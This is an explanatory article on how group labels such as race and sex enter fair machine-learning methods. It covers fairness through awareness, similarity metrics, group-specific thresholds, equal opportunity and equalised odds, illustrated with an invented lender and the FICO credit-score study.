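# Group labels in fair machine learning: fairness through awareness, group-specific thresholds and race-adjusted scores

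## What does it mean for a prediction to use a group label?

Banks, courts and hospitals make many decisions about people with the help of predictions, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, whether a defendant will commit another crime, or how well a patient's kidneys work. A machine-learning model learns patterns from records of past cases and applies them to a new person. Fair machine learning is the branch of computer science that studies whether these predictions, and the decisions based on them, treat people fairly. A group label is the recorded value of a characteristic such as race or sex, for example "Black" or "female". Researchers have long disagreed about whether a model should ever receive group labels as input.

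The simplest rule is that a prediction should not use a group label. Researchers call this "fairness through unawareness", which *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026) defines as the view that an algorithm is fair as long as it makes no explicit use of protected attributes, such as race and sex. The rule is easy to state and check, but a model that never receives anybody's race can still treat racial groups differently because, as *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) points out, where a person lives can stand in for race.

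The label can also carry information that the rest of the record lacks. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) observe in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that a woman is usually less likely to go on to commit a violent crime than a man with a similar criminal record. A risk score that ignores sex can therefore overstate the danger a woman poses, and a judge who relies on it may treat her too harshly. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, have adopted sex-specific risk tools for this reason.

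### Scores, thresholds and an invented lender

A score is a number that estimates how likely an outcome is, or how large a quantity is, for one person. For a yes-or-no outcome $Y$ and a person with recorded features $x$, the ideal score is the probability $P(Y=1 \mid X=x)$, which is the share of people with the same recorded features who have the outcome. This share does not determine what any one of them will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that a score of 0.7 may be accurate if seven in ten of the people who receive it reoffend, even though the other three do not.

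To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, which is the score at which the decision changes. For example, a lender with threshold $t$ grants a loan when the applicant's score $s(x)$ satisfies $s(x) \ge t$. The right threshold depends on how bad it is to lend to someone who defaults, compared with turning away someone who would have repaid the loan. Somebody has to make that comparison, though data can inform it.

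A hypothetical lender has 2,000 applicants, half in group A and half in group B. Its model sorts them into low, middle and high scores without receiving the group label. Unlike a real lender, it also knows who would repay if it lent to everyone.

| Group | Score | Would repay | Would not repay | Total | Share who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | 50 | 300 | 350 | 14% |
| A | Middle | 150 | 150 | 300 | 50% |
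| A | High | 300 | 50 | 350 | 86% |
| **A** | **All** | **500** | **500** | **1,000** | **50%** |
| B | Low | 90 | 485 | 575 | 16% |
| B | Middle | 120 | 180 | 300 | 40% |
| B | High | 90 | 35 | 125 | 72% |
| **B** | **All** | **300** | **700** | **1,000** | **30%** |

The base rate of a group is the share of its members who have the outcome, here 50% in A and 30% in B. It doesn't show why the groups differ. Group B's rate might be lower because its members earn less, because earlier lenders gave them worse terms, or, with real data, because the records are wrong. A reader's view of what the lender owes group B may well depend on the reason.

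Suppose the lender grants loans to everyone with a middle or high score. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome (here, repayment) who receive the positive decision. It is 90% in A (450 of 500) and 70% in B (210 of 300). The false positive rate is the share of people *without* the outcome who receive the positive decision, and it is 40% in A (200 of 500) and 31% in B (215 of 700). If the lender raises the threshold and lends only to high scorers, the false positive rates fall to 10% in A and 5% in B, but the true positive rates also fall, to 60% and 30%. The lender cannot reject more defaulters this way without also rejecting people who would have repaid. Equal opportunity, a widely used fairness criterion, requires the groups to have the same true positive rate. Equalised odds, also widely used, requires them to have the same false positive rate as well.

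Statistical parity requires that each group receive the favourable decision at the same rate. The lender fails this test at either threshold, approving 65% of A and 42.5% of B at the lower one, and 35% of A and 12.5% of B at the higher one. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) shows that even a classifier that never makes a mistake violates parity when base rates differ. Here, a lender that made no mistakes would approve 50% of A and 30% of B. Anyone who asks for statistical parity in this case therefore needs an argument other than accuracy.

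Calibration holds when people who receive the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. The lender's score fails this test as well. Among middle scorers, 50% in A would repay, compared with 40% in B. Among high scorers, the rates are 86% in A and 72% in B. Low scorers repay at nearly the same rate in both groups, with B slightly ahead. A loan officer who had learned from group A to read "middle" as an even chance of repayment would overestimate the chance that middle scorers in B would repay.

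Brian Hedden, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, holds that calibration within groups is the only one of the usual statistical criteria that fairness requires, because without it the same score is different evidence for members of different groups. Lily Hu replies that a score calibrated for one pair of groups, such as men and women, will be miscalibrated for some of the other groups to which the same people belong, unless the score is perfect. Corbett-Davies and Goel worry that calibration is too easy to achieve. In their example, a bank that wants to keep out minority applicants scores people by neighbourhood alone and ignores their income and credit history. If minority and majority residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank still turns away creditworthy people who live in neighbourhoods with high default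 rates.

These definitions came to wide attention through COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Courts in many parts of the United States use it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Although COMPAS does not take race as an input, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. A false positive here harms the defendant, whereas in the loan example it gives the applicant money. Defenders of the tool answered that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Both claims were true. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, then proved that when base rates differ, no imperfect score can equalise both error rates and also carry the same predictive meaning in each group.

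### Three places where a label can enter

To say that a method "uses race" is ambiguous, because the label can enter at different stages and with different effects.

A group label can be used in training only. The people who build the model use the labels of past cases to choose among possible formulas, but the finished formula does not take a label as input. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) describes a decision tree trained this way, with the penalty for each positive or negative prediction adjusted according to the person's group so that the tree balances accuracy against statistical parity. The invented lender could do the same with its old loan files and never ask a new applicant about group membership. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call such methods "disparate learning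 processes". The methods are appealing because they are meant to make results more equal while applying one formula to everybody, though Lipton and his co-authors doubt that they work as well as this suggests.

The label can also be an input to the score, so that $s(x)$ becomes $s(x, g)$, where $g$ is the person's group. Without the label, the lender's best single estimate of the chance of repayment for all 600 middle scorers is 45%, since 270 of them would repay. If the lender refits its model with the label, the estimate becomes 50% for middle scorers in A and 40% for those in B. These estimates are more accurate because they match each group's repayment rate in the table. Suppose the lender's policy is to lend whenever the estimated chance of repayment is at least 42%. Under the single estimate, every middle scorer gets a loan. Under the more accurate estimates, the 300 middle scorers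 in B get no loans, including the 120 who would have repaid.

The lender can instead leave the label out of the score and use group-specific thresholds, granting a loan to a member of group $g$ when $s(x) \ge t_g$. If the lender requires a high score from members of A but only a middle score from members of B, then B's middle scorers get loans and A's do not. This is the reverse of what happened when the label went into the score, so which group gains depends on how the lender uses the label.

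A lender can do both. Lipton and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the most accurate rule that satisfies statistical parity estimates each person's chance with the label as an input, then compares the estimate with a threshold that also depends on the label.

An attribute-aware method takes the group label as an input when it scores or decides about a person, whether the label is used in the score or in the threshold. An attribute-blind method does not receive the label at that point, even if its makers used the label in training. Other writers make the same distinction in different terms. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2018) uses "A-aware" and "A-blind" classification, where A is the protected attribute. Corbett-Davies and Goel borrow "anti-classification" from legal scholars for the principle that decisions should not use protected attributes at all.

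### Two meanings of "awareness"

The word "awareness" has caused some confusion because it originally had a different meaning in this field. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed that a fair classifier must treat similar people similarly. Applying this rule requires a similarity metric, a function that measures how alike two people are for a particular decision. The paper states that this metric is the source of the "awareness" in its title. The term therefore refers to awareness of how people compare for the task, which may or may not include their group labels.

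Recent work still uses "fairness through awareness" in that sense. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) treats the phrase as the original name for what most people now call individual fairness. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) turns the idea into a statistical test, which matches people in the protected group with similar people outside it and checks whether the model classifies them alike. The matching uses the Mahalanobis distance between people's recorded features, a standard measure that accounts for features that vary together. All four forecasting models in the study failed the test.

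"Awareness" has also come to be used more loosely, to mean that a method uses group labels. In *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, Divol and Gaucher (2024) divide the statistical literature into an "awareness framework", where the prediction function may use the sensitive attribute directly, and an "unawareness framework", where it may not. This is the same as the division between attribute-aware and attribute-blind methods, and it does not involve similarity between individuals.

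Wang, Qinami and colleagues use "fairness through awareness" more loosely still in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (2019). They trained image classifiers on pictures of ten kinds of object, five shown almost always in colour and five almost always in greyscale, as a stand-in for activities that photographs link with one sex. An ordinary classifier learned the false link between colour and object and scored 88.5% on balanced test images. Training a classifier to be blind to colour lowered the score to about 84%. Their "fairness through awareness" classifier had twenty outputs, one for each pairing of object and colour type, from which they then removed the link by calculation. Its better versions reached 90.3%. This classifier needs the colour label only in training. It can classify a new image without one by adding up its outputs over colour and greyscale, so it is attribute-blind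 by the moment-of-decision test, despite its name.

The two meanings of "awareness" can also differ in the loan example. A lender that compares people by score alone, and treats equal scores equally, satisfies the similarity rule under that metric without using a group label. If the lender adopts group-specific thresholds, it becomes attribute-aware and breaks the rule, because two middle scorers now get different decisions. But somebody could object that a middle scorer in A and a middle scorer in B were never quite alike, since one has a 50% chance of repaying and the other 40%. On that view, a good metric has to take the group into account, so following the similarity rule also means using the label. Whether the two meanings coincide therefore depends on the choice of metric, which the word "awareness" doesn't specify.

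### A label for each person

All of this assumes that the label exists. An attribute-aware method needs a label for every person it scores. A method that uses labels only in training needs them for the past cases, as does anyone who computes true positive rates by group to check whether a system is fair. Even classifiers designed to handle errors in the labels need labels to train on, according to *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (2023).

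Technical papers rarely discuss where the labels come from. In *Identities are not Interchangeable*, Angelina Wang (2025) notes that papers often begin by letting A be the protected attribute, "e.g., race or gender", with one value for the privileged group and the rest for the unprivileged. She finds that race in this literature generally means Black and White, and gender means man and woman, which leaves multiracial and non-binary people, among others, without a clear category.

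For the invented lender, too, the function $s(x, g)$ and the threshold $t_g$ are undefined if an applicant leaves the group field blank or writes in something other than A or B. If that applicant is a middle scorer, the estimate is 50% using the first group's row, 40% using the other's, and 45% ignoring group. With lending set to begin at 42%, the applicant would get a loan at 50% or 45% and be refused at 40%.

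## What did "fairness through awareness" originally propose?

In a 2011 preprint, published in 2012, Dwork and colleagues proposed the rule that similar people must be treated similarly. They had online advertising in mind. In 2010 the Wall Street Journal had described how a tracking company sorted a website's visitors into 66 market segments, which the bank Capital One used to choose which credit card to show each visitor. A system like this can steer members of a minority towards worse offers.

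Dwork and colleagues do not trust the vendor, their name for the business that makes the offers, so they leave the classifying to a separate data owner, such as the advertising network. The vendor states how much it would lose from each possible decision, and an outside body, perhaps a regulator or a civil rights organisation, supplies a public similarity metric. The vendor can pursue any aim within the metric's limits.

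### Similar people, similar chances

Let $V$ be the set of people and $A$ the set of outcomes, for example "admit" and "refuse". The metric gives a distance $d(x,y)$ between any two people, here running from 0 (alike for this task) to 1 (entirely unlike). The classifier $M$ does not assign a person an outcome directly. It assigns a probability to each outcome, and a lottery with those probabilities settles the decision. The fairness rule is

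$$D(Mx, My) \le d(x,y) \quad \text{for every pair } x, y,$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. One choice for $D$ is the statistical distance

$$D_{tv}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{a \in A} |P(a) - Q(a)|.$$

With only two outcomes, this is the difference between the two people's chances of admission. If two applicants are at distance 0.1 and one has a 60% chance of admission, the other's chance must be between 50% and 70%.

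The lottery lets the chance of admission rise gradually. A rule without one has to switch from refusal to admission at some point, and two nearly identical people on either side of that point get opposite decisions. Even with a lottery, two people with the same 60% chance can get different outcomes, and the equal odds may be little comfort to the one who is refused.

Statistical distance can be small even when one person is much more likely than another to get a rare outcome. Chances of 1% and 5% differ by only 0.04, although the second is five times the first. Dwork and colleagues offer a second measure, $D_\infty$, which is the logarithm of the largest ratio between two people's chances of the same outcome. Under this measure, a distance of 0.1 means that neither person's chance of any outcome can be more than about 1.11 times the other's.

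### The vendor's choice as a linear program

Many classifiers can satisfy the condition, including one that gives everybody the same 50% chance, so the choice among them depends on the vendor's preferences. A loss function $L(x,a)$ represents the vendor's loss when person $x$ receives outcome $a$, and the data owner looks for the classifier with the lowest average loss among those that satisfy the condition. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently.

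Suppose three applicants $x$, $y$ and $z$ have distances $d(x,y) = 0.2$, $d(y,z) = 0.3$ and $d(x,z) = 0.5$. The vendor wants to admit $x$ and $y$ and refuse $z$, and loses 1 for each decision that goes against its wishes. If $p_x$, $p_y$ and $p_z$ are the chances of admission, its expected loss is $(1-p_x) + (1-p_y) + p_z$.

| $p_x$ | $p_y$ | $p_z$ | Vendor's loss | Does it meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
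| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No, $y$ and $z$ differ by 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes |

No permitted choice has a loss below 0.7, because $p_z$ must be at least $p_y - 0.3$, which makes the loss at least $1.7 - p_x$, and $p_x$ cannot exceed 1. The vendor has no reason to prefer one of the last two rows to the other, although both $y$ and $z$ would be better off in the last one. The fairness condition does not settle the choice either, because it limits only the gaps between people.

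The condition also does not determine who should be treated better. Dwork and colleagues give the example of two advertisers who share a metric of creditworthiness, one seeking customers with good credit and the other seeking customers with poor credit. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, note that a metric can require that two people be treated similarly, but not that one be treated at least as well as the other.

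### What statistical parity alone permits

Dwork and colleagues argue that if a regulator demanded only statistical parity, without a metric, a vendor could comply and still treat individuals very badly. Suppose the invented lender must approve 300 people from each group. It could choose 300 high scorers from group A and 300 low scorers from group B. About 257 of those from A would repay, but only about 47 of those from B, and the lender could then cite the defaults as a reason to stop lending to B. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. If the metric places high scorers in A close to high scorers in B, the Lipschitz condition prevents this scheme, because the lender could not approve high scorers in A while refusing those in B.

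Parity can also fail when a decision-maker ignores group membership. In another of the paper's examples, the most talented students in a minority culture go into science and engineering, while the most talented students elsewhere go into finance. A firm that looks for talent by recruiting economists can hire at equal rates from both groups and still choose the wrong people from the minority. A third problem is that parity for a group does not guarantee parity for its subgroups. An advertiser can show a product to members of a minority who are likely to want it and to an equal share of other people who almost certainly do not, so nearly everyone who responds comes from the minority.

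### When similar treatment leads to parity

Dwork and colleagues also show that whether the Lipschitz condition alone produces statistical parity depends on the Earthmover distance between the groups. If each group is a pile of earth spread over the metric space, this is the smallest average distance the earth must be moved to turn one pile into the other. For two groups of equal size, it is the average distance between partners when each member of one group is paired with a different member of the other so as to make that average as small as possible.

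The approval chances of two people paired in the matching can differ by at most the distance between them, so the two groups' approval rates can differ by at most the average of those distances. Dwork and colleagues prove that, for statistical distance, some permitted classifier always reaches this limit as long as the metric obeys the triangle inequality and no distance exceeds 1.

Suppose the invented lender's metric compares scores only, with low and middle scores 0.5 apart, middle and high scores 0.5 apart, and low and high scores 1 apart. To make group A's scores match group B's, 22.5% of A would have to move from high to low, a distance of 1. The Earthmover distance is therefore 0.225, and no permitted rule can open a gap of more than 22.5 percentage points between the groups' approval rates. A lender that always approves high scorers, approves middle scorers half the time and never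 approves low scorers reaches that limit, with 50% of A and 27.5% of B approved. Whoever sets the distances also determines how large the gap can be. If each step between scores were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the limit would be 9 percentage points.

### Fair affirmative action

When the groups are far apart, the Lipschitz condition allows very unequal results. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with a loan advertisement. In a population of 1,000, let $S$ be a protected group of 100 people and $T$ the other 900. A metric based on credit scores splits the population into two clusters that are far apart. The low-credit cluster contains 90 members of $S$ and 90 of $T$, and the high-credit cluster contains 10 and 810. If the vendor shows its better loan only to the high-credit cluster, 90% of $S$ and 10% of $T$ see the worse one.

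Although these offers may seem fair because they follow people's ability to repay, a vendor hostile to $S$ could replace the worse offer with an advertisement that drives customers away. It would then lose 90% of $S$ but only 10% of $T$. Adding statistical parity to the full Lipschitz condition does not help much, because the two groups can have equal chances of seeing the better loan only if the two clusters do. Credit would then no longer affect the offers.

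The authors' solution, which they call fair affirmative action, insists on parity and relaxes the Lipschitz condition between the groups, while keeping it within each group. It has two steps:

1. The data owner gives each member of $S$ a set of possible counterparts in $T$, with a probability for each. Taken together, the counterparts must be spread evenly over $T$. Similar members of $S$ must have similar counterparts, and the average distance between people and their counterparts must be as small as possible.
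2. The data owner solves the linear program for $T$ only, with a loss function that also counts the vendor's losses on the members of $S$ matched to each person. Each member of $S$ then receives the treatment of a counterpart drawn at random.

In the loan example, 90% of $T$ has high credit, so 90% of the counterparts assigned to members of $S$ must too. The ten high-credit members of $S$ get high-credit counterparts, and each of the other 90 has an 8 in 9 chance of getting one. If the vendor still shows the better loan to high-credit members of $T$ and the worse loan to the rest, a low-credit member of $S$ sees the better loan about 89% of the time, while a low-credit member of $T$ never sees it. Parity holds exactly, at 90% in each group, but only because the vendor treats low-credit members of the two groups differently, although they are alike under the metric.

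Dwork and colleagues call this preferential treatment. One defence they mention is that the metric may miss potential that people lacked the resources to develop. On that view, it would be more direct to change the metric so that the strongest members of $S$ count as similar to the strongest members of $T$. They leave open what to do when protected groups overlap, as those defined by race and by sex do.

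### Where the group label enters

The basic linear program has no term for group membership. Group membership can still affect its results through the loss function, if the vendor values customers from one group less, or through the metric, if its designers consider group membership when deciding who is similar. The Lipschitz condition limits the effect of a biased loss function, but it cannot correct a biased metric.

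Sometimes the metric has to use the group label. In the example of the talented students, an engineer from one culture resembles a financier from the other, but nobody can tell without knowing which culture each comes from. Dwork and colleagues also mention college admissions offices that add points to the test scores of students from disadvantaged groups. The classifier can still be attribute-blind, because the metric's designers need not share the labels with it. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, 2018) describes a setting where the designers can see sensitive attributes that the classifier cannot, for legal reasons, for example.

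Calculating the Earthmover distance between groups also requires group labels, but it does not change how anyone is treated. Fair affirmative action, by contrast, is attribute-aware because it applies one formula to members of $T$ and another to members of $S$.

### Who can supply the metric?

The framework assumes that someone can supply a metric for how similar any two people are. Dwork and colleagues admit that this is one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and Jung and colleagues call the source of the metric "one of the primary obstacles" to the framework's adoption.

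Dwork and colleagues argue that institutions already use metrics of similarity between people. A bank that relies on credit scores, or a college that combines grades with test results, has in effect decided which applicants are similar. Publishing the metric would let other people dispute and improve it. When nobody knows the true similarities, Dwork and colleagues would accept the best approximation society can agree on. They expect machine learning to help measure how similar members of the same group are, but think comparisons between groups may need human insight.

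Metrics for comparing people exist, but the ones in use may not be fair. Kim and colleagues point out that credit scores may carry the effects of past discrimination. Measuring how far apart two records are is not enough either. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit one, who look very different on paper but may have a similar risk of stroke. Cerbone (2021), in *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics*, worries that the definition is circular, because somebody must first decide which similarities should count. Cerbone thinks public agreement on the metric could answer this worry, in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, who held that rules are fair if people accept them knowing they will apply to everyone.

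The original linear program also needs a distance for every pair of applicants, which means 1,999,000 distances for the invented lender's 2,000 applicants. Kim and colleagues reduce the work by asking experts about a small random sample of pairs, but they give up the guarantee for every individual. Their rule instead requires that, within each of many sets of pairs, the average difference in predictions exceed the average distance by no more than a small margin. The number of distances they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, provided that no set is too rare in the sample.

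How well the rule protects people depends on which sets it compares. If it compared only whole racial groups, and one group had better credit on average, a classifier could still favour that group's unqualified members over qualified members of the other group. Kim and colleagues therefore use a large collection of overlapping sets, such as all those that a short decision tree can pick out. People whose similarity is too complicated for such a tree to capture may get no protection.

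### Asking people who is alike

Other researchers have tried to make the questions easier. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2019) argues that experts find it hard to say how similar two people are, but easier to say whether they are equally deserving. The method links equally deserving pairs in a "fairness graph", which may cover only a small sample of people. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) relies mainly on comparisons, such as whether person A is more similar to B or to C, plus a few numerical distances. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) still described the literature on learning a fair metric as scarce.

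Experiments with human raters have had mixed results. In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) asked 20 Americans who had served on juries to rate how likely each of 200 defendants was to reoffend, then learned metrics from the ratings for 140 defendants and tested them on the other 60. The learned metrics were much better than plain distance between records at identifying which of two defendants had a rating closer to a third's, but only slightly better at predicting the ratings themselves. The study assumes that the jurors' predictions reveal a fairness metric, although nobody asked them what would be fair.

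Jung and colleagues used people's direct judgments of fairness instead of a metric. They showed each of 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of defendants, with race included in the records, and asked which pairs a fair system should treat equally. They then looked for the most accurate classifier that respected each student's answers. Some students' demands could be met with almost no loss of accuracy, while others' could be met only by moving towards random guessing. The number of demands explained only part of the difference. When they pooled all 1,432 demands, the most accurate classifier broke about a quarter of them, so the whole loss of accuracy came from enforcing that quarter. Jung and colleagues warn that the students were not people COMPAS affects, and that nobody should base policy on their answers.

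Work on the problem continued in 2025 and 2026. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) proposes a test of whether race belongs in the metric. Crowdworkers see pairs of defendants whom a metric rates as very similar but who received very different risk scores, and judge whether the difference in scores is fair. If they accept more of these differences when the metric includes race, that is evidence for leaving race out. *FairExpand* (2025) addresses network data in which similarities are available for only some pairs of people.

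Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, learn a metric entirely from questions of the form "is person $i$ more similar to $j$ or to $k$?" Unlike Ilvento's method, theirs allows for mistaken answers. They assume a judge is more likely to answer correctly when the two distances differ more. For example, if the squared distances are 1 and 2, the judge picks the closer person 73% of the time. Olson and colleagues prove that their estimate approaches the true metric as the number of people grows. In their experiments, classifiers trained on the estimated metric were as fair under the true one to within 1%. But they generated both the true metric and the answers by computer, including hundreds of thousands of answers about just 120 artificial people. The results show that the method can recover a metric that exists,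 but they are not evidence that human judges share one.

Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, used human judges and separated two questions that a single distance combines: which people are similar, and how large a gap between their scores is acceptable. Ten annotators compared 500 pairs of Black defendants, and ten compared 500 pairs of white defendants, without seeing race. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.55 and 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Another 60 people then judged whether score gaps between similar defendants were acceptable. Black respondents typically accepted gaps of up to about 0.04 and white respondents up to about 0.06, but the study could not establish that the two populations differ.

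When Shah trained a model with these limits instead of a looser limit of 0.10, the rate of violations fell from 22% to 3%, while accuracy fell only from 68.1% to 67.2%. This test used somewhat different features from those the annotators had judged, so it does not directly measure how much accuracy would be lost by following their views. Shah also removed all observed violations without changing any decisions at a threshold of 0.5, by shrinking every score's distance from 0.5 to a tenth of its original size. This works because a threshold can turn even a tiny gap in scores into opposite decisions. It would not work in the original proposal, where the score is the person's actual chance of the outcome.

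Shah's judges compared defendants only within each racial group. Shah warns that if a model relied on these comparisons alone, it could give everyone in one group a score of 0 and everyone in the other a score of 1. To prevent this, someone has to decide which Black defendants are similar to which white defendants. Dwork and colleagues thought these comparisons between groups might require human insight.

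## How do group-specific thresholds work?

A lender without an agreed similarity metric may still have records of who repaid their loans. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) use such records to define fairness. They compare how often a decision-maker is wrong in each group and remove the differences by giving each group its own threshold.

### Equal opportunity and equalised odds

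Let $Y=1$ mean that an applicant would repay, $\hat{Y}=1$ that the lender approves the loan, and $G$ the applicant's group. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=B).$$

It requires nothing for people who would default. Equalised odds adds the same condition for them:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, G=B).$$

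The two conditions compare the groups' true positive rates and false positive rates. With a single threshold, the hypothetical lender meets neither condition, whether it lends only to high scorers or also to middle scorers.

A lender that never made a mistake would pass both tests but could fail statistical parity. Hardt and his co-authors count this as an advantage of their tests, since a lender gets closer to passing them by predicting more accurately.

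### A curve for each group

The method changes only how the lender turns scores into decisions and leaves the model unchanged, which researchers call post-processing. The lender chooses the thresholds using the scores, group labels and outcomes of past applicants. It then needs only a new applicant's score and label to make a decision. Because the decision uses the label, the method is attribute-aware. The lender does not need the applicant's file or any knowledge of how the score works, so it can use the method even if it buys its scores from a credit bureau.

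For each group, the lender plots the false positive rate (horizontally) against the true positive rate (vertically) at every possible threshold. Statisticians call the result a ROC curve, short for "receiver operating characteristic". The invented lender's score has only three values, so each curve has only four corners:

| Lender approves | A: false positive rate | A: true positive rate | B: false positive rate | B: true positive rate |
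|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| High scorers | 10% | 60% | 5% | 30% |
| Middle and high scorers | 40% | 90% | 31% | 70% |
| Everybody | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The lender can reach the points between the corners by using a lottery. If it approves all of group A's high scorers and a random half of the group's middle scorers, group A has a false positive rate of 25% and a true positive rate of 75%, midway between two corners. The lender can also reach any point below the curve, down to the diagonal where the two rates are equal, by making its decisions more random, but it needs a better score to get above the curve.

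A higher curve means the score is better at telling a group's repayers from its defaulters. When 31% of each group's defaulters get loans, 81% of repayers in group A can get them, but only 70% in group B. The curve's height measures the score's accuracy, not how often people in the group default.

### Fixed thresholds for equal opportunity

Equal opportunity requires only the true positive rate to match across groups. As the lender lowers a group's threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom, that group's true positive rate climbs from 0% to 100%. If the score is fine-grained, the rate passes through every value in between, so each group has a threshold that produces whatever rate the lender chooses. One fixed threshold per group is therefore enough, and the lender can search for the shared rate that costs it least.

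Suppose the invented lender aims to approve 60% of the repayers in each group. In A, it does this by approving only high scorers. In B, approving only high scorers reaches 30% of repayers, and adding all the middle scorers reaches 70%. The lender therefore approves B's high scorers and a random 75% of its middle scorers, which gives 90 repayers from each band, or 180 of 300. It needs a lottery only because the score is so coarse. With a finer score, it would set B's threshold inside the middle band.

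The false positive rates are now 10% in A (50 of 500) and about 24% in B (170 of 700). A person who would default is more than twice as likely to get a loan in B as in A, and equal opportunity allows this.

### Why equalised odds usually needs a lottery

A fixed threshold determines both a group's true positive rate and its false positive rate, so two groups can have the same pair of rates only where their ROC curves meet. All curves meet at the two ends, where the lender approves nobody or everybody, but they may not meet at any useful point in between. With three or more groups, all the curves would have to pass through the same point. *Attainability and Optimality* (Tang and Zhang, 2022) proves that a rule without randomness can satisfy equalised odds only under restrictive conditions on the data.

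Hardt and colleagues solve this with lotteries, which open up the area under each curve. The lender picks a point that lies on or below every group's curve and brings each group to it. A group whose curve passes through the point may need only a fixed threshold. Any other group $g$ gets a lower threshold $\underline{t}_g$, an upper threshold $\overline{t}_g$ and a probability $p_g$. For an applicant with score $s$,

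$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid s, g) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s < \underline{t}_g \\ p_g & \text{if } \underline{t}_g \le s < \overline{t}_g \\ 1 & \text{if } s \ge \overline{t}_g. \end{cases}$$

In the loan example, suppose the lender leaves its decisions for B unchanged, with a false positive rate of 24% and a true positive rate of 60%. A's true positive rate is already 60%, but its false positive rate is only 10%, so the lender has to give loans to more of A's defaulters without giving loans to more of its repayers. It could approve 5 in 7 of A's high scorers and 4 in 7 of its middle scorers. (It needs two probabilities here because the score is coarse. With a finer score, it would need only $p_g$.) Compared with the equal opportunity rule, the lender turns away 100 high scorers in A and approves about 171 middle scorers instead. The number of A's repayers who get loans stays at 300, while the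 number of defaulters who do rises from 50 to about 121.

The group with the lowest curve therefore sets the limit for all the others. Hardt and colleagues write that an equalised odds classifier "must classify everyone as poorly as the hardest group".

### The aim decides which group gets the lower threshold

So far, B has had the lower threshold, but a lender interested only in profit would give B the higher one. Suppose the lender earns 56 on each repaid loan and loses 44 on each default, so it breaks even when 44% of borrowers repay. Among middle scorers, 50% repay in A and 40% in B, so lending to them is profitable only in A. The most profitable rule therefore sets the threshold at middle for A and at high for B, which leads to the same decisions as including the group label in the score.

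The true positive rates are then 90% in A and 30% in B. If the lender had to use one threshold for everybody, it would approve all the middle scorers, because 45% of them repay overall, and the rates would be 90% and 70%. Letting this lender use the group label therefore triples the gap between the groups, from 20 to 60 percentage points. Who benefits from group-specific thresholds depends on what the lender wants from them. Whether it is fair to set them in either direction is a separate question.

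### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues tried their method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, divided into four race groups: Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and Black. The scores range from 300 to 850 and come from TransUnion, a credit bureau. The paper calls them FICO scores, after the best-known brand. A person counted as a defaulter if they failed to pay a debt on any account for at least 90 days during the following 18 to 24 months.

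Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best rates, and about 82% of people with that score did not default. The study therefore assumes a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay, which means it loses as much on one default as it earns on about 4.6 repaid loans. The study then compares five rules, each with the most profitable thresholds it allows. The last column of the table applies the same rules to the invented lender, which breaks even at 44%.

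| Rule | What it requires | Share of maximum profit, FICO study | Share of maximum profit, invented lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing; each group gets its most profitable threshold | 100% | 100% |
| Group-blind | One threshold for everybody | 99.3% | 94% |
| Equal opportunity | Equal true positive rates | 92.8% | 88% |
| Equalised odds | Equal true and false positive rates | 80.2% | 76% |
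| Statistical parity | Equal approval rates | 69.8% | 87% |

In the FICO study, ignoring race cost the lender almost nothing. But under both the race-blind rule and the maximum-profit rule, Black people who would not default found it much harder to qualify for loans than other non-defaulters. Statistical parity reversed this. Equal opportunity removed the difference for less than a quarter of what parity cost. Equalised odds made loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters in every group and cost more than twice as much as equal opportunity, because the scores were most accurate for white people and the lender could no longer use that extra accuracy.

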